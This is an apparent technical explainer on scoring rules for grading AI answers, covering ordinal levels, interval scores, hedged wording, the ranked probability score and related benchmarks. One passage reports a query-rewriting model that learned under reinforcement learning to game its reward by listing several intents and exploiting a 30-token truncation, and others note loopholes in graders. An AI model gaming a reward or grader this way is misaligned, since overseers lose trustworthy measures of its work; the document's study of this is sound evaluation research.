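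"Usually" refers to the base rates, which are the shares of each level in the whole test. The answer with the best expected score therefore depends on these rates, as it does under SEEPS, the equivalent score for rain forecasts. In an example from Taggart and Loveday, a forecaster puts the chance of a dry day at 40%, light rain at 50% and heavy rain at 10%. The forecast with the best expected score is "dry" where 30% of days are dry, "light" where 50% are, and "heavy" where 80% are. A benchmark graded this way would reward models for knowing the mix of answers in the test set. Adding easy low-risk contracts to the test could change the best answer to a question about a different contract.

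Equitable scores don't reliably make answers match the true frequencies either, although meteorologists have often recommended them for that reason. Taggart and Loveday simulated a forecaster with correct beliefs predicting three equally likely levels. The forecaster chose the middle level too often when it optimized for credit that fell evenly with distance from the correct level, and too rarely when it optimized for an equitable score. Both distortions were larger when the forecaster was less certain.

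### Why an equitable score can still reward hedging

In *The impenetrable hedge*, Jolliffe (2008) examines three properties that forecasters associate with avoiding hedging, and says that none is fully understood. In meteorology, hedging means issuing a forecast that differs from one's judgement, a broader meaning than playing safe between several possible truths.

| Property | Kind of answer | Requirement |
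|---|---|---|
| Propriety | Stated probabilities | Reporting the actual belief gives the best expected score |
| Consistency | One answer, chosen by a stated instruction | Following the instruction gives the best expected score |
| Equitability | Any | All constant and random answers have the same expected score |

Propriety and consistency concern what an informed answerer should say, while equitability concerns only answers that contain no information. Under an equitable score, a forecaster who is guessing can't gain by switching guesses, but Hogan and colleagues point out that a forecaster with some skill might still gain by changing their answers.

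Jolliffe's slides, *Playing the score*, had conjectured that equitability makes hedging impossible when the answer is a category. The slides show that this holds for an equitable yes-or-no score, where changing some "yes" forecasts to "no", or the reverse, lowers the score. It fails with three levels, because in the example above, a model that is right on 60% of its "medium" answers can raise its expected score by changing them all to "low".

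The word "hedging" causes some of the confusion. As Hogan and colleagues summarize Jolliffe's argument, a forecaster's real belief is almost always a set of probabilities. So any single level stated as certain differs from that belief and is a hedge in the meteorological sense. It makes more sense to ask whether the forecaster followed a sensible instruction for turning the probabilities into one level, and whether the score is consistent with that instruction.

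Giving half marks for a near miss on a three-level scale is consistent with the instruction "give the median level". The equitable table is consistent with an instruction that few designers would put in a prompt. The model would have to add up its probabilities from the lowest level, do the same for the base rates, and answer with the level at which its own total overtakes the base-rate total. Sometimes this happens at two levels, and choosing between them takes a further calculation.

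Asking for probabilities removes the need for an instruction, but a designer then usually has to give up equitability. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, by Jolliffe and Stephenson, proves that the two properties conflict for a wide class of yes-or-no scores. When a forecaster's belief equals the base rate, equitability requires every stated probability to have the same expected score, while a strictly proper score must give the true belief the highest. Taggart and Loveday found scores that are equitable and proper, but not strictly proper, by allowing sudden jumps in the marks. In the yes-or-no case, these scores distinguish forecasts only by whether they are above the base rate. With a base rate of one third, a forecast of 35% gets the same score as one of 95%. Jolliffe and Stephenson consider propriety more fundamental than equitability for probabilities.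 The usual choice is the ranked probability score, which is proper and takes the order of the levels into account.

### Starting from the cost of each mistake

When the answer must be a single level, a designer can choose the instruction first and derive the marks from it. Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2021) do this for weather warnings in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*. They object to equitable scores partly because these reward warning of a rare event even when it is very unlikely. If an event occurs less than 1% of the time, issuing a warning improves the expected result under an equitable yes-or-no score once the probability exceeds 1%. The resulting false alarms could reduce the public's trust in the service.

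In their method, the designer weights each boundary between levels by how much it matters to be on the correct side, and chooses a number α that sets how heavily to penalize answers that are too low relative to those that are too high. An answer that is too low loses α times the weight of every boundary it missed, and one that is too high loses 1 − α times the weight of every boundary it wrongly crossed. The answer with the highest expected score is the highest level for which the probability that the correct level is at least that high exceeds 1 − α. When α is 0.5, this is the median. The weights don't affect which answer has the highest expected score, so a designer can use them to emphasize the important boundaries without rewarding the model for shifting its answer up or down.

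For the patient with chest pain, level 1, the most urgent, counts as the highest. If underestimating urgency and overestimating it are equally bad, the rule rewards level 2, because the chance of level 1 is only 40% and the chance of level 1 or 2 is 55%. If underestimating is three times as bad, α is 0.75 and a level needs only a 25% chance that the case is at least that urgent, so level 1 scores best. The answer is still cautious, but the caution now reflects a penalty that someone chose.

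The same marks can show whether a system's answers tend to be too low or too high. Taggart and colleagues compared an automated rain forecast with one that meteorologists had edited, at 110 places in New South Wales over two years. They penalized a miss three times as heavily as a false alarm. The two forecasts had almost the same average penalty, and the difference could easily have been due to chance. But misses made up 87% of the automated forecast's penalty and only 49% of the edited one's. A benchmark with ordered levels can likewise report separate totals for the marks lost on answers that were too low and on answers that were too high.

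## Grading ranges and answers that name several candidates

The rules so far all grade a single number or level. When models choose their own wording, they often write something looser, such as "between 40 and 60", "either Haydn or Mozart" or "roughly 50, possibly far more". Such answers can show a reader how sure the model is, but they can also earn marks while giving almost no information if the grader accepts any answer that doesn't rule out the correct one.

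### Why the widest range and the longest list win

If a grader marks a range correct whenever it contains the true value, the range's expected grade is the probability that it contains that value. Widening a range can never lower this probability. "Between zero and a billion" therefore scores at least as well as "between 40 and 60" on any question, and a model that always gave it would be marked correct on nearly every question about a price or distance.

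Lists work the same way. Suppose a model is asked who composed a piece of music and gives four composers probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The table shows the expected grade for naming the one, two, three or four most likely composers, with the best in bold.

| Names given | Any correct name earns 1 | Credit divided by number of names | Any correct name earns 1, minus 0.2 per name |
|---|---|---|---|
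| 1 | 0.50 | **0.50** | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | **0.40** |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 4 | **1.00** | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Dividing the credit by the number of names gives the model no more reason to add a second candidate than exact matching does, because the average probability of the names on a list can't exceed that of the likeliest one. Deducting 0.2 of full credit for each name instead rewards listing every candidate that is more than 20% likely. This suits tasks where someone will check each candidate, such as a mechanic with a list of possible faults. The designer can set the deduction by comparing the cost of a wasted check with the value of finding the fault.

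### The interval score

With a range, the obvious thing to charge for is width. The standard rule is the interval score, which Winkler published in 1972. For a range from a to b,

score = (b − a) + (2/α) × (distance by which the truth falls outside the range)

Here α is the probability that the range is supposed to leave out, so α is 0.1 for a 90% range and the multiplier 2/α is 20. Lower scores are better. If a model answers "40 to 60" and the truth is 70, the score is 20 + 20 × 10 = 220. If the truth is 55, the score is just the width, 20. A range of 30 to 80 would score 50 in both cases.

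Raising the upper limit by one unit always adds 1 to the width, but it reduces the penalty by 20 if the truth lies above the range. Raising it is therefore worthwhile as long as the truth has more than a 1 in 20 chance of being higher. This makes the best upper limit the 95th percentile of the model's belief, and by the same argument the best lower limit is the 5th percentile. Statisticians call this the equal-tailed range, because the same probability lies beyond each end.

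Brehmer and Gneiting show that, apart from rescaling and similar harmless changes, the interval score is the only rule that rewards the equal-tailed range and meets two conditions. The rule must treat misses above and below the range alike, and it must give the same score when every number shifts by the same amount.

The range requested in the prompt has to be the one that the score rewards. Suppose a model's belief about a waiting time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of ten days, so it is highest at zero and tails off. The narrowest range with a 90% chance of containing the truth is 0 to 23 days, while the equal-tailed range (5th to 95th percentile) is 0.5 to 30 days. Their expected interval scores are 43.0 and 39.7, where lower is better, so a model that gave the narrowest range as requested would score worse. Brehmer and Gneiting prove that no scoring function reliably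 rewards the shortest range across the kinds of belief that matter in practice, so changing the scoring rule would not solve this. Asking for any range with a 90% chance of containing the truth has the same problem, since many ranges qualify. Asking for the 5th and 95th percentiles by name is safer.

Evaluators often report coverage, the share of questions on which the range contained the truth. Coverage alone is easy to game, because a model could hit a 90% target exactly by giving an enormous range on nine questions out of ten and a range that can't contain the truth on the tenth. Reporting the interval score as well exposes this.

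Coverage can also mislead when the answers are small whole numbers. In an example from Brehmer and Gneiting, the outcomes 0, 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, and the forecaster has to give an 80% range. The ranges 1 to 2, 0 to 2, 1 to 3 and 0 to 3 all have the same expected interval score, 3, although their coverage runs from 80% to 100%. So coverage above the target doesn't prove that a model was too cautious about a count.

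### How well models set their ranges

In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called FermiEval from science-olympiad Fermi problems, whose answers are powers of ten. They tested small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on 500 questions and asked for ranges at confidence levels from 90% to 99.8%. On average, the 99% ranges contained the correct answer only 65% of the time.

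Asking for more confidence made little difference. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the truth 63% of the time at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model answers each query from only part of its probability distribution and ignores the tails. If that part held 65% of the probability in an otherwise accurate distribution, the 90% ranges would contain the truth 59% of the time (0.90 × 65%) and the 99% ranges 64%, which is close to GPT-4o-mini's results. This is still a hypothesis, but if it is right, a developer can recover the correct limits by asking the same question many times and taking a low percentile of the lower limits and a high percentile of the upper ones.

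The main correction they tested was conformal prediction. Using 500 other questions with known answers, they measured how far each true answer fell outside the model's range, counting the distance as negative if it fell inside. For a 99% target, they found the distance that about 99% of those answers did not exceed, and moved both limits of every new range outwards by that distance. Coverage came close to the target for all three models. The average interval score fell by 25% for 90% ranges and 59% for 99% ranges.

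This correction widens every range by the same amount, so it doesn't help a model distinguish hard questions from easy ones. It also relies on the new questions resembling the old ones. A benchmark meant to measure how well a model estimates its own uncertainty should report the uncorrected ranges too.

Another of their methods built the ranges from the probabilities that GPT-4o-mini assigned to the first token of its answer. Coverage of the 90% ranges rose from 63% to 85%, which would look like a clear improvement on its own, but the interval score worsened from 27.9 to 33.3.

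Larger and newer models also set their ranges too narrowly. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested eleven models on 1,000 forecasting questions drawn from news articles, such as how large the world's silver shortfall would be in 2025. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026. The models could search an archive of about 320,000 news articles before giving a 90% range. In the April 2026 results, none reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%, while DeepSeek v3.2 was lowest at 61.5%.

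The questions differ widely in scale, so the benchmark applies the interval score to the logarithms of the limits and the truth. A range from 50 to 200 then gets a penalty of 1.4 whatever the units, and a truth of 400 adds another 13.9. The score still rewards giving the 5th and 95th percentiles, because taking logarithms doesn't change the order of values. The method doesn't work for quantities that can be zero or negative, such as a change in profits.

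The next table gives the results for two models, with and without a confidence level in the prompt. Lower interval scores are better.

| Model | Prompt | Coverage | Log interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Asks for 90% | 75.3% | 7.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | No level stated | 68.2% | 11.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Asks for 90% | 73.6% | 7.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No level stated | 67.0% | 10.71 |

GPT-5.4 has the higher coverage in both settings and Claude Opus 4.6 has the better score. Results differ much more between prompts than between models. A benchmark that specifies only "a range" partly tests how the model interprets that instruction.

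Qin and Andriushchenko found that coverage was worst for large numbers. Most models covered more than 80% of true values between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000. Part of this gap could come from grouping the questions by outcome. This puts unexpectedly large outcomes in the top group, and even a well-calibrated forecaster would miss more of those.

The widths did carry some information, since all the models tended to give wider ranges on questions where the middle of the range was further from the truth. More reasoning also helped some of them. In a version of the test without the search tool, Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65% at low effort to 73% at high effort. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, so models released since April 2026 may be closer to the target.

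### Hedged wording and the grader that reads it

Unlike a numeric range, a written answer such as "either Haydn or Mozart" has no width to measure, so the grader has to decide whether it counts as an answer at all. When Haas and colleagues had SimpleQA's original grader mark the same replies ten times, hedges and soft refusals were among the replies whose marks varied most.

Under the revised instructions for SimpleQA Verified, the grader should look only at the part of the reply that directly answers the question. A reply may mention several candidates if it eventually commits to one, and the grader then judges that one. If it never commits, it counts as "not attempted" and gets no credit, even if one of the candidates is right. A doubtful tone doesn't affect the grade, so "It may be James" is wrong if the answer isn't James.

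What this does to the ranking depends on how the benchmark scores unattempted questions. Its headline figure is the harmonic mean of two rates, the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. This works out as

score = 2 × correct ÷ (all questions + attempted questions)

An extra attempt raises the score on average if its chance of being right is more than half the current score. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.6%, so it would gain on average by attempting any question it has more than about a 28% chance of answering correctly.

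The rule lowers the scores of models that often decline to commit. Claude Opus 4 committed to an answer on 35.5% of the questions and was right on 54.1% of those, for a headline score of 28.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro committed on 98.9% and was right on 55.9% of those, for a headline score of 55.6%. If the benchmark instead subtracted a point for every wrong answer and gave zero for unattempted questions, Claude Opus 4 would score 2.9% and move from seventh to fourth among the thirteen models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro would score 11.7%.

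The instructions on numbers may leave a loophole. In one example, the accepted range is 118,000 to 122,000. An answer of "100k" is incorrect, but "around 100k" counts as not attempted because it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference. The instructions don't specify whether "around 120k" is correct. If the grader accepts it, a model could add "around" to every number and keep full credit for its right answers, while some of its wrong answers would count as not attempted instead of incorrect. A benchmark team could check this by grading the same numbers with and without "around".

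### Rewards that teach a model to cover several possibilities

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to list several candidates, even if nobody intended it, when doing so earns a higher reward. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that rewrites search queries for a short-video platform, using the last video the person watched to infer what they want. The reward came from the platform's own relevance model, and was high when the rewritten query matched videos that people had clicked and low when it matched videos that they had ignored.

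During a pilot, the rewriter learned to add clauses naming several things the person might have meant. The relevance model scored queries slightly higher when they shared more words with a video, and the clicked videos tended to cover more topics than the ignored ones. The extra clauses therefore raised the match with clicked videos and hardly changed the match with the rest. The relevance model also read only the first 30 tokens of a query, so a rewrite was not penalised for running past that limit.

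The measures based on the reward kept improving. The team noticed the problem because it also tracked the average length of the rewrites and how often they hit the limit. It then added a small penalty for length and another for hitting the limit. Together, these take about 3% off the reward of a rewrite cut off at 30 tokens. In a comparison on the same week of data, the penalties reduced the average length from 27.6 to 22.9 tokens and the share of rewrites that hit the limit from 82% to 38%. The match with clicked videos also improved slightly.

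This penalty applies to length, but the fault was naming several intents. A rewriter could still gain by naming three short intents in under 25 tokens, where the penalty doesn't apply. Wen and colleagues conclude more generally that developers can't tell from a reward how a model is gaming it, so they need to monitor measures that the reward doesn't include.

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains a model to write long image captions and penalizes the hedging itself. A judge model compares each caption with a reference caption, checks every difference against the image and lists the errors, which lower the reward. The judge is instructed to count "A or B" or "possibly A" as an error if the image clearly shows the right answer, and to accept such wording if the image is ambiguous.

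A program also counts hedging phrases such as "possibly", "appears" and "A or B". Each caption gets one free phrase per 90 words, and each extra phrase multiplies the reward by e^(−0.1), or about 0.905. A 180-word caption with five such phrases has three extra and keeps 74% of its reward. According to the paper, a model might still learn to hedge in ways the program doesn't detect.

### The cost to honest uncertainty

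Penalties for hedging also lower the scores of models that are right to be unsure. If a photo is too blurred to tell a cat from a dog, "a cat or a dog" is the most accurate description available. The captioning judge can allow for that, but the phrase counter doesn't take the image into account, so justified and evasive hedges both count against the quota.

The captioning reward can even score a guess higher than an honest hedge. Suppose the judge finds ten differences to check, the rest of the caption is perfect and the model has used up its free phrases. In the version of the reward that counts only the model's own errors, a serious false claim lowers the reward by 0.10, leaving out a detail lowers it by about 0.08 and one more hedge lowers it by about 0.095, so hedging is never the best option. If the model estimates that a claim is 70% likely to be wrong, the reward still favours stating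 it as fact, which loses only 0.07 on average. Whether hedging is worthwhile depends on how many differences the judge happens to find. With five instead of ten, errors lower the reward by twice as much, and hedging becomes the better choice once the claim is more than about 48% likely to be wrong.

SimpleQA Verified has a milder form of the same problem. It gives "either Haydn or Mozart" the same grade as "I don't know", even though the first answer narrows the possibilities to two composers.

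Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, offer a way to grade text without penalizing particular words. Their setting is a class in which students review each other's homework and the instructor's review serves as the truth. They build on ElicitationGPT, a method that Wu and Hartline proposed in 2024:

1. A language model reads the instructor's reviews of an assignment and lists the points they make, such as whether the first step of a proof is correct.
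2. For each point, the language model records whether the instructor and the student agree with it, disagree with it or don't address it.
3. If the student doesn't address a point, the method treats this as stating the base rate, which is how often the point holds across all the submissions.
4. A proper scoring rule compares the student's position with the instructor's.

Suppose 20% of submissions have a faulty first step. One of the scoring rules they describe gives these grades:

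| Student's review | Grade if the step is faulty | Grade if it is correct | Expected grade at the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Faulty" | 1 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| "Correct" | 0 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| "I'm not sure", or no comment | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A student who hasn't read the proof has an expected score of 0.5 whatever they write, so admitting ignorance scores as well on average as bluffing. Taking a position raises the expected score only for a student who has learned something. One who reads the proof and comes to think a fault is 50% likely can expect 0.69 for writing "faulty", and one who puts the chance at 5% can expect 0.59 for "correct". The guarantee for uninformed students holds even if the language model misreads their reviews. If a language model instead gives each review an overall score, invented comments can raise the expected score.

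The original method's scores had a correlation of only 0.29 with the marks instructors gave the reviews. Lu and colleagues adjusted the grades for each point to fit those marks as closely as possible while keeping the rule proper, and the correlation rose to 0.72 across 516 reviews. They had only about 23 reviews per assignment to fit, so the match could be weaker on new reviews.

The method doesn't yet cover most of the hedged wording that models produce. In theory it could treat "probably correct" as a probability of, say, 70%. But the students' reviews either took a side or gave no information, so the researchers tested only agreement, disagreement and silence. The method also takes its base rates from many submissions for the same assignment, and a benchmark of unrelated questions has no equivalent.

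A benchmark designer who controls the prompt can usually avoid interpreting hedges by asking for the uncertainty in separate fields. "Roughly 50, possibly far more" might become a median of 50, a 5th percentile of 35 and a 95th percentile of 400, which the grader can score with absolute error and the interval score. "Either Haydn or Mozart" might become 50% for Haydn, 40% for Mozart and 10% for anyone else, which the grader can score with a proper scoring rule. The grader then doesn't need to penalize hedged wording, because the model can express its doubt in the separate fields.

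## Grading stated probabilities with the ranked probability score and its rivals

When a model states a probability for each of several ordered levels, graders usually mark it with the ranked probability score (RPS). The RPS is a penalty, so lower scores are better. Edward Epstein introduced it in a meteorology journal in 1969, and it has become a major tool for judging forecasts, according to *Scoring Systems for Probabilistic Forecasts of Ranked Categories based on the RPS* (2014).

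### Calculating the RPS

The contract from the section on ordered scales is a good test case because giving half marks for a near miss rewarded the least likely answer. The model gives low risk a probability of 0.4, medium 0.2 and high 0.4. Suppose the risk turns out to be low.

1. Add up the stated probabilities from the lowest level. The model gives 0.4 to "low" and 0.6 to "medium or lower".
2. Do the same for the truth, with a probability of 1 on the true level. The risk is low, so both totals are 1.
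3. Square the difference at each step: (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 and (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16.
4. Take the average, which is 0.26.

The last total, over all the levels, is always 1 for both and needs no comparison. With K levels, the formula is

RPS = (1/(K − 1)) × Σ (Pᵢ − Yᵢ)², summed over i = 1 to K − 1

Here Pᵢ is the stated probability that the truth is at level i or lower, and Yᵢ is 1 if it is and 0 otherwise. The score runs from 0 to 1. Some papers leave out the division by K − 1, so their scores on a four-level scale run from 0 to 3.

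Epstein's own formula, which Williamson, Almond and Mislevy (2013) reproduce in *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables*, reverses the modern scale, giving 0 to the worst forecast and 1 to the best. It looks quite different from the modern formula but equals exactly one minus the modern score.

### Why an honest answer scores best

Each cut between two levels corresponds to a yes-or-no question. For the contract, the questions are "Is the risk low?" and "Is it medium or lower?" The squared difference at a cut is the Brier score for that question, so the RPS is the average of K − 1 Brier scores.

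Suppose a model believes that the answer at one cut is yes with probability q, but states p. Its expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right depends only on the belief. The second is zero if p equals q and positive otherwise, so the model does best by stating q. If the model states the probability it believes for each level, the total at every cut also matches its belief, and no other set of level probabilities does this. Reporting the belief therefore gives a better expected RPS than any other report, which makes the RPS a strictly proper scoring rule.

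The table shows this for the contract.

| Stated probabilities (low, medium, high) | RPS if low | RPS if medium | RPS if high | Expected RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 (honest) | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.26 | **0.240** |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.244 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.400 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.500 |

Certainty in "medium" now brings an average penalty of 0.40, which the model can reduce to 0.24 by reporting its actual beliefs. Small departures from honesty add very little to the penalty, though. Giving each level a probability of one third adds only 0.004 per question, and the average difference would reach two standard errors only after about 144 questions like this one.

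Williamson and colleagues point out that the RPS penalty grows evenly with distance, which treats the levels as equally spaced. A designer who considers the spacing unequal can weight the cuts differently, as in the scheme for weather warnings described earlier. The weighted score is still strictly proper because reporting honest probabilities minimizes the expected penalty at each cut separately.

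### A single certain answer brings back plain distance

If a model puts 100% on one level, its error is 1 at every cut between its answer and the truth, and 0 at the other cuts. The RPS is then the absolute distance between the two in levels, divided by K − 1, which gives exactly the same result as the evenly falling credit described earlier.

A benchmark team gains nothing by treating stored answers such as "medium" as 100% forecasts and grading them with the RPS. "Medium" would still beat both ends of the scale, scoring 0.40 against 0.50 (lower is better). The improvement comes from asking for probabilities, and it disappears if the model puts all its probability on one level regardless of what it believes.

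### Numeric answers and the CRPS

For a numeric answer, every point on the scale can serve as a cut. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the squared errors over all of them:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

F(x) is the stated probability that the outcome is at most x, y is the true value, and 1{x ≥ y} is 0 below the truth and 1 from there upwards. If the stated distribution has a finite mean, a second formula gives the same number:

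CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

X and X′ are two independent draws from the stated distribution. The first term is the average distance of a draw from the truth, and the second offsets the spread that an honest but uncertain forecast must have.

For the software project, the model gave 10 hours a probability of 0.4, 20 hours 0.3 and 100 hours 0.3. Suppose the project takes 20 hours. The model's cumulative probability is 0.4 between 10 and 20 hours, where it should be 0, and 0.7 between 20 and 100 hours, where it should be 1. The first formula gives 10 × 0.4² + 80 × 0.3² = 1.6 + 7.2 = 8.8 hours. The second gives 28 − 19.2, which is also 8.8.

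The CRPS is in the same units as the answer, and for a single number it equals the absolute error. The best single answer for this project was 20 hours, with an expected error of 28 hours. Stating the full probability distribution instead lowers the expected CRPS to 19.2 hours.

The second formula is convenient for language models because a grader can apply it to a handful of sampled answers. But the usual method averages |X − X′| over all pairs, including each answer paired with itself, which understates the spread. With two samples per question, a model whose answers follow its belief about the software project would score 28.8 on average, worse than the 28 it would get by always answering 20. The grader would therefore reward the model for hiding its uncertainty. Leaving out the self-pairs corrects this and lowers the average score for answers that follow the model's belief to 19.2.

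A model can also state a set of quantiles. The grader then penalizes each one as described earlier for the 75th percentile, with weights that fit the quantile. Twice the average penalty over many evenly spaced quantiles approximates the CRPS. The interval score penalizes the two ends of a range in much the same way.

Questions with large numerical answers dominate an average CRPS. For positive quantities, taking logarithms of the forecasts and the true values before scoring, as QuantSightBench does with ranges, avoids this and keeps the score proper. It can also change which of two imperfect models scores better.

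### How the Brier and logarithmic scores differ

Two other proper scores are common. The Brier score for several levels adds up the squared errors of the individual probabilities, Σ(pᵢ − yᵢ)², where yᵢ is 1 for the true level and 0 for the rest. The logarithmic score, or ignorance score, is −log₂ of the probability on the true level, so a forecast with 50% on the true level scores 1 bit and one with 25% scores 2 bits.

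Neither the Brier score nor the log score takes the order of the levels into account. Galdran gives the example of a patient at the lowest of three levels. Two forecasts each put 25% on the lowest level, but the first puts the other 75% on the middle level and the second puts it on the highest. Both get a Brier score of 1.125 and a log score of 2 bits. The second forecast would have declared the patient severely ill, and its RPS is worse, at 0.56 compared with 0.28 for the first.

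With only two outcomes there is a single cut, so the RPS is the same as the ordinary yes-or-no Brier score. Guan and Tung (2026), in *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes*, note this about the RPS values they report for games that one team wins and the other loses. Forecasting 50% for every such game would score 0.25. In one regional league, both of their models did worse, scoring 0.27 and 0.32.

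The log score gives an infinite penalty to a model that puts 0% on something that then happens, so one such zero makes the average over a thousand questions infinite. Graders usually prevent this by requiring a minimum probability, such as 1%, on every level. The Brier score and the RPS don't need a minimum because their penalties have a fixed maximum. For numeric answers, the log score also needs a probability density, which a few sampled answers don't supply.

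### When the middle level turns out to be right

The RPS can rate one forecast above another even though it put less probability on the true level. In the example below, slightly adapted from one of Galdran's, the true level is medium.

| Forecast | Low, medium, high | RPS | Brier | Log score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 | **0.09** | 0.54 | 1.32 |
| B | 0.45, 0.55, 0 | 0.10 | **0.41** | **0.86** |

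Forecast B put 55% on the right answer and A only 40%, and both the Brier and log scores rate B higher. The RPS rates A higher because it squares the error at each cut. A's error is 0.3 at both cuts, while B's is 0.45 at the lower cut and zero at the upper one. After squaring, B's single error is penalised more than A's two smaller ones combined.

A more extreme case is a forecast of 50% low, 0% medium and 50% high. If the truth is medium, it scores 0.25, better than the 0.28 for a forecast of 75% low and 25% medium. So the RPS can rank a forecast that gave the truth 0% above one that gave it 25%.

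This is consistent with the proof, which is about averages. Suppose B's probabilities are correct. When the truth is low, which happens 45% of the time, B scores 0.15 and A scores 0.29. B does slightly worse than A when the middle level occurs but much better when it doesn't, so over many such questions B averages 0.12 and A averages 0.18.

The result on a single question can still matter when the RPS is used for another purpose. *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (Haas, Killmaier and colleagues, 2026) uses it to turn a model's probabilities into a set of plausible levels. The set includes every level that would give the forecast an RPS at or below a threshold set from past cases. The honest forecast for the contract would score 0.16 if the truth were medium and 0.26 if it were low or high. A threshold of 0.20 would therefore keep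 only medium, the least likely level, while a threshold of 0.26 or more would keep all three. The method deliberately centres its sets on the median and leaves no gaps. That suits a case where doctors expect a patient to live either less than one year or more than five, provided the threshold is high enough to include both ends.

### Should a score reward being close?

Football forecasters have argued about this for over a decade. The outcomes of a match are ordered, with a draw between a home win and an away win. Constantinou and Fenton (2012), in *Solving the Problem of Inadequate Scoring Rules*, said that the scores used in earlier studies were inadequate because they ignored this order, and recommended the RPS. They supported their argument with five invented matches, each with a result and two forecasts, one of which they considered better. The table shows each forecast's probabilities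 for a home win, draw and away win, and which forecast each score favours.

| Result | Their favoured forecast | The other forecast | RPS (favoured, other) | Brier favours | Log favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 1, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0, 0.005 | theirs | theirs |
| Home | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.025, 0.156 | theirs | theirs |
| Draw | 0.35, 0.3, 0.35 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.123, 0.185 | theirs | tie |
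| Home | 0.6, 0.25, 0.15 | 0.6, 0.15, 0.25 | 0.091, 0.111 | tie | tie |
| Home | 0.57, 0.33, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.097, 0.100 | other | other |

Of the scores they compared, only the RPS ranked the forecasts as they did in every match. Their choice in the last match is the most contentious, because the forecast they favoured gave a lower probability than the other to the home win that happened. They defended it as "more indicative of a home win" because it gave the away side so little chance. That forecast would also have been more useful to someone betting against an away win.

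Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, objects that one result can't show which forecast was better. If the real chances in the first match were 90% for a home win and 10% for a draw, the second forecast was perfect, and a home win was still the likely result. In the last example, moving three percentage points from the draw to the away win, to give 0.57, 0.30 and 0.13, is enough to make the RPS favour the other forecast. For the bettor, Wheatcroft proposes turning the forecasts into a yes-or-no forecast of an away win and scoring that separately.

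The first objection is sound, but it applies equally to the complaint about forecasts A and B above, which is also based on how a score handles a single outcome.

Wheatcroft then tested how quickly each score identifies a perfect forecaster. The first experiment used the five pairs of forecasts. For each simulated match, a coin toss decided which forecast in the pair gave the true probabilities, and the result was drawn from those probabilities. One forecaster always reported the correct forecast and the other the wrong one. Wheatcroft counted how often each score ranked the perfect forecaster first after a given number of matches.

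On the last pair, the log score beat both rivals at almost every number of matches. On the fourth, the Brier and log scores did about equally well and the RPS was clearly slower. The two forecasts in that pair give the home win the same probability and differ only in how they divide the rest between a draw and an away win. The Brier and log scores compare draws directly with away wins. The RPS is slower because the difference between the two forecasts' scores depends only on whether the away side won, which groups draws with home wins that don't help show which forecast is better. By my calculation from the means and variances of the score differences, the RPS needs roughly 60% more matches to reach the same confidence.

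In the second, more realistic experiment, Wheatcroft converted bookmakers' odds on 39,343 matches into probabilities, drew one set at random as the real chances, and simulated a result. The imperfect forecaster reported another set from the same pool, whose three probabilities differed from the real ones by an average of less than 0.01, 0.025, 0.05 or 0.1. At the two strictest limits, the log score picked out the perfect forecaster most often, followed by the Brier score and then the RPS. At the two looser limits, the Brier score and the RPS were generally too close to separate, and the log score still tended to be significantly better than both.

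These results support using the log score to identify which of two forecasters is exactly right. The forecaster with the better total log score is the one who gave the actual results, taken together, the higher probability. If the two are equally likely to be the right one, choosing that forecaster gives the best possible chance of picking correctly, so the design nearly guaranteed the log score's success. Real benchmarks compare models that are all wrong to some degree, and Wheatcroft largely leaves to future work the question of which imperfect forecasts deserve the better score.

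Proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently, even on a yes-or-no question. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 51% gets a better expected Brier score than one of 90%, but a worse expected spherical score. Both scores are proper, so a forecast of 70% does best on average under each.

Galdran's evidence for the RPS has the opposite bias. He trained a neural network to grade heart scans on three levels and retinal photographs on five. He then sorted the network's test predictions by each score, removed the worst step by step, and measured quadratic weighted kappa on the rest. A larger area under the resulting curve means removing badly scored predictions raised kappa faster.

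| Score used for sorting | Area, heart scans | Area, retinal photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 13.46 | 17.36 |
| Log | 13.56 | 17.44 |
| RPS | 14.76 | 17.81 |
| Galdran's modified RPS | 14.95 | 17.86 |

Kappa penalizes distant misses most, so it favors scores that do the same, such as the ranked probability score (RPS). The experiment shows that the RPS finds the predictions that are furthest off, which is useful for error analysis, but it doesn't show that the RPS identifies better probabilities.

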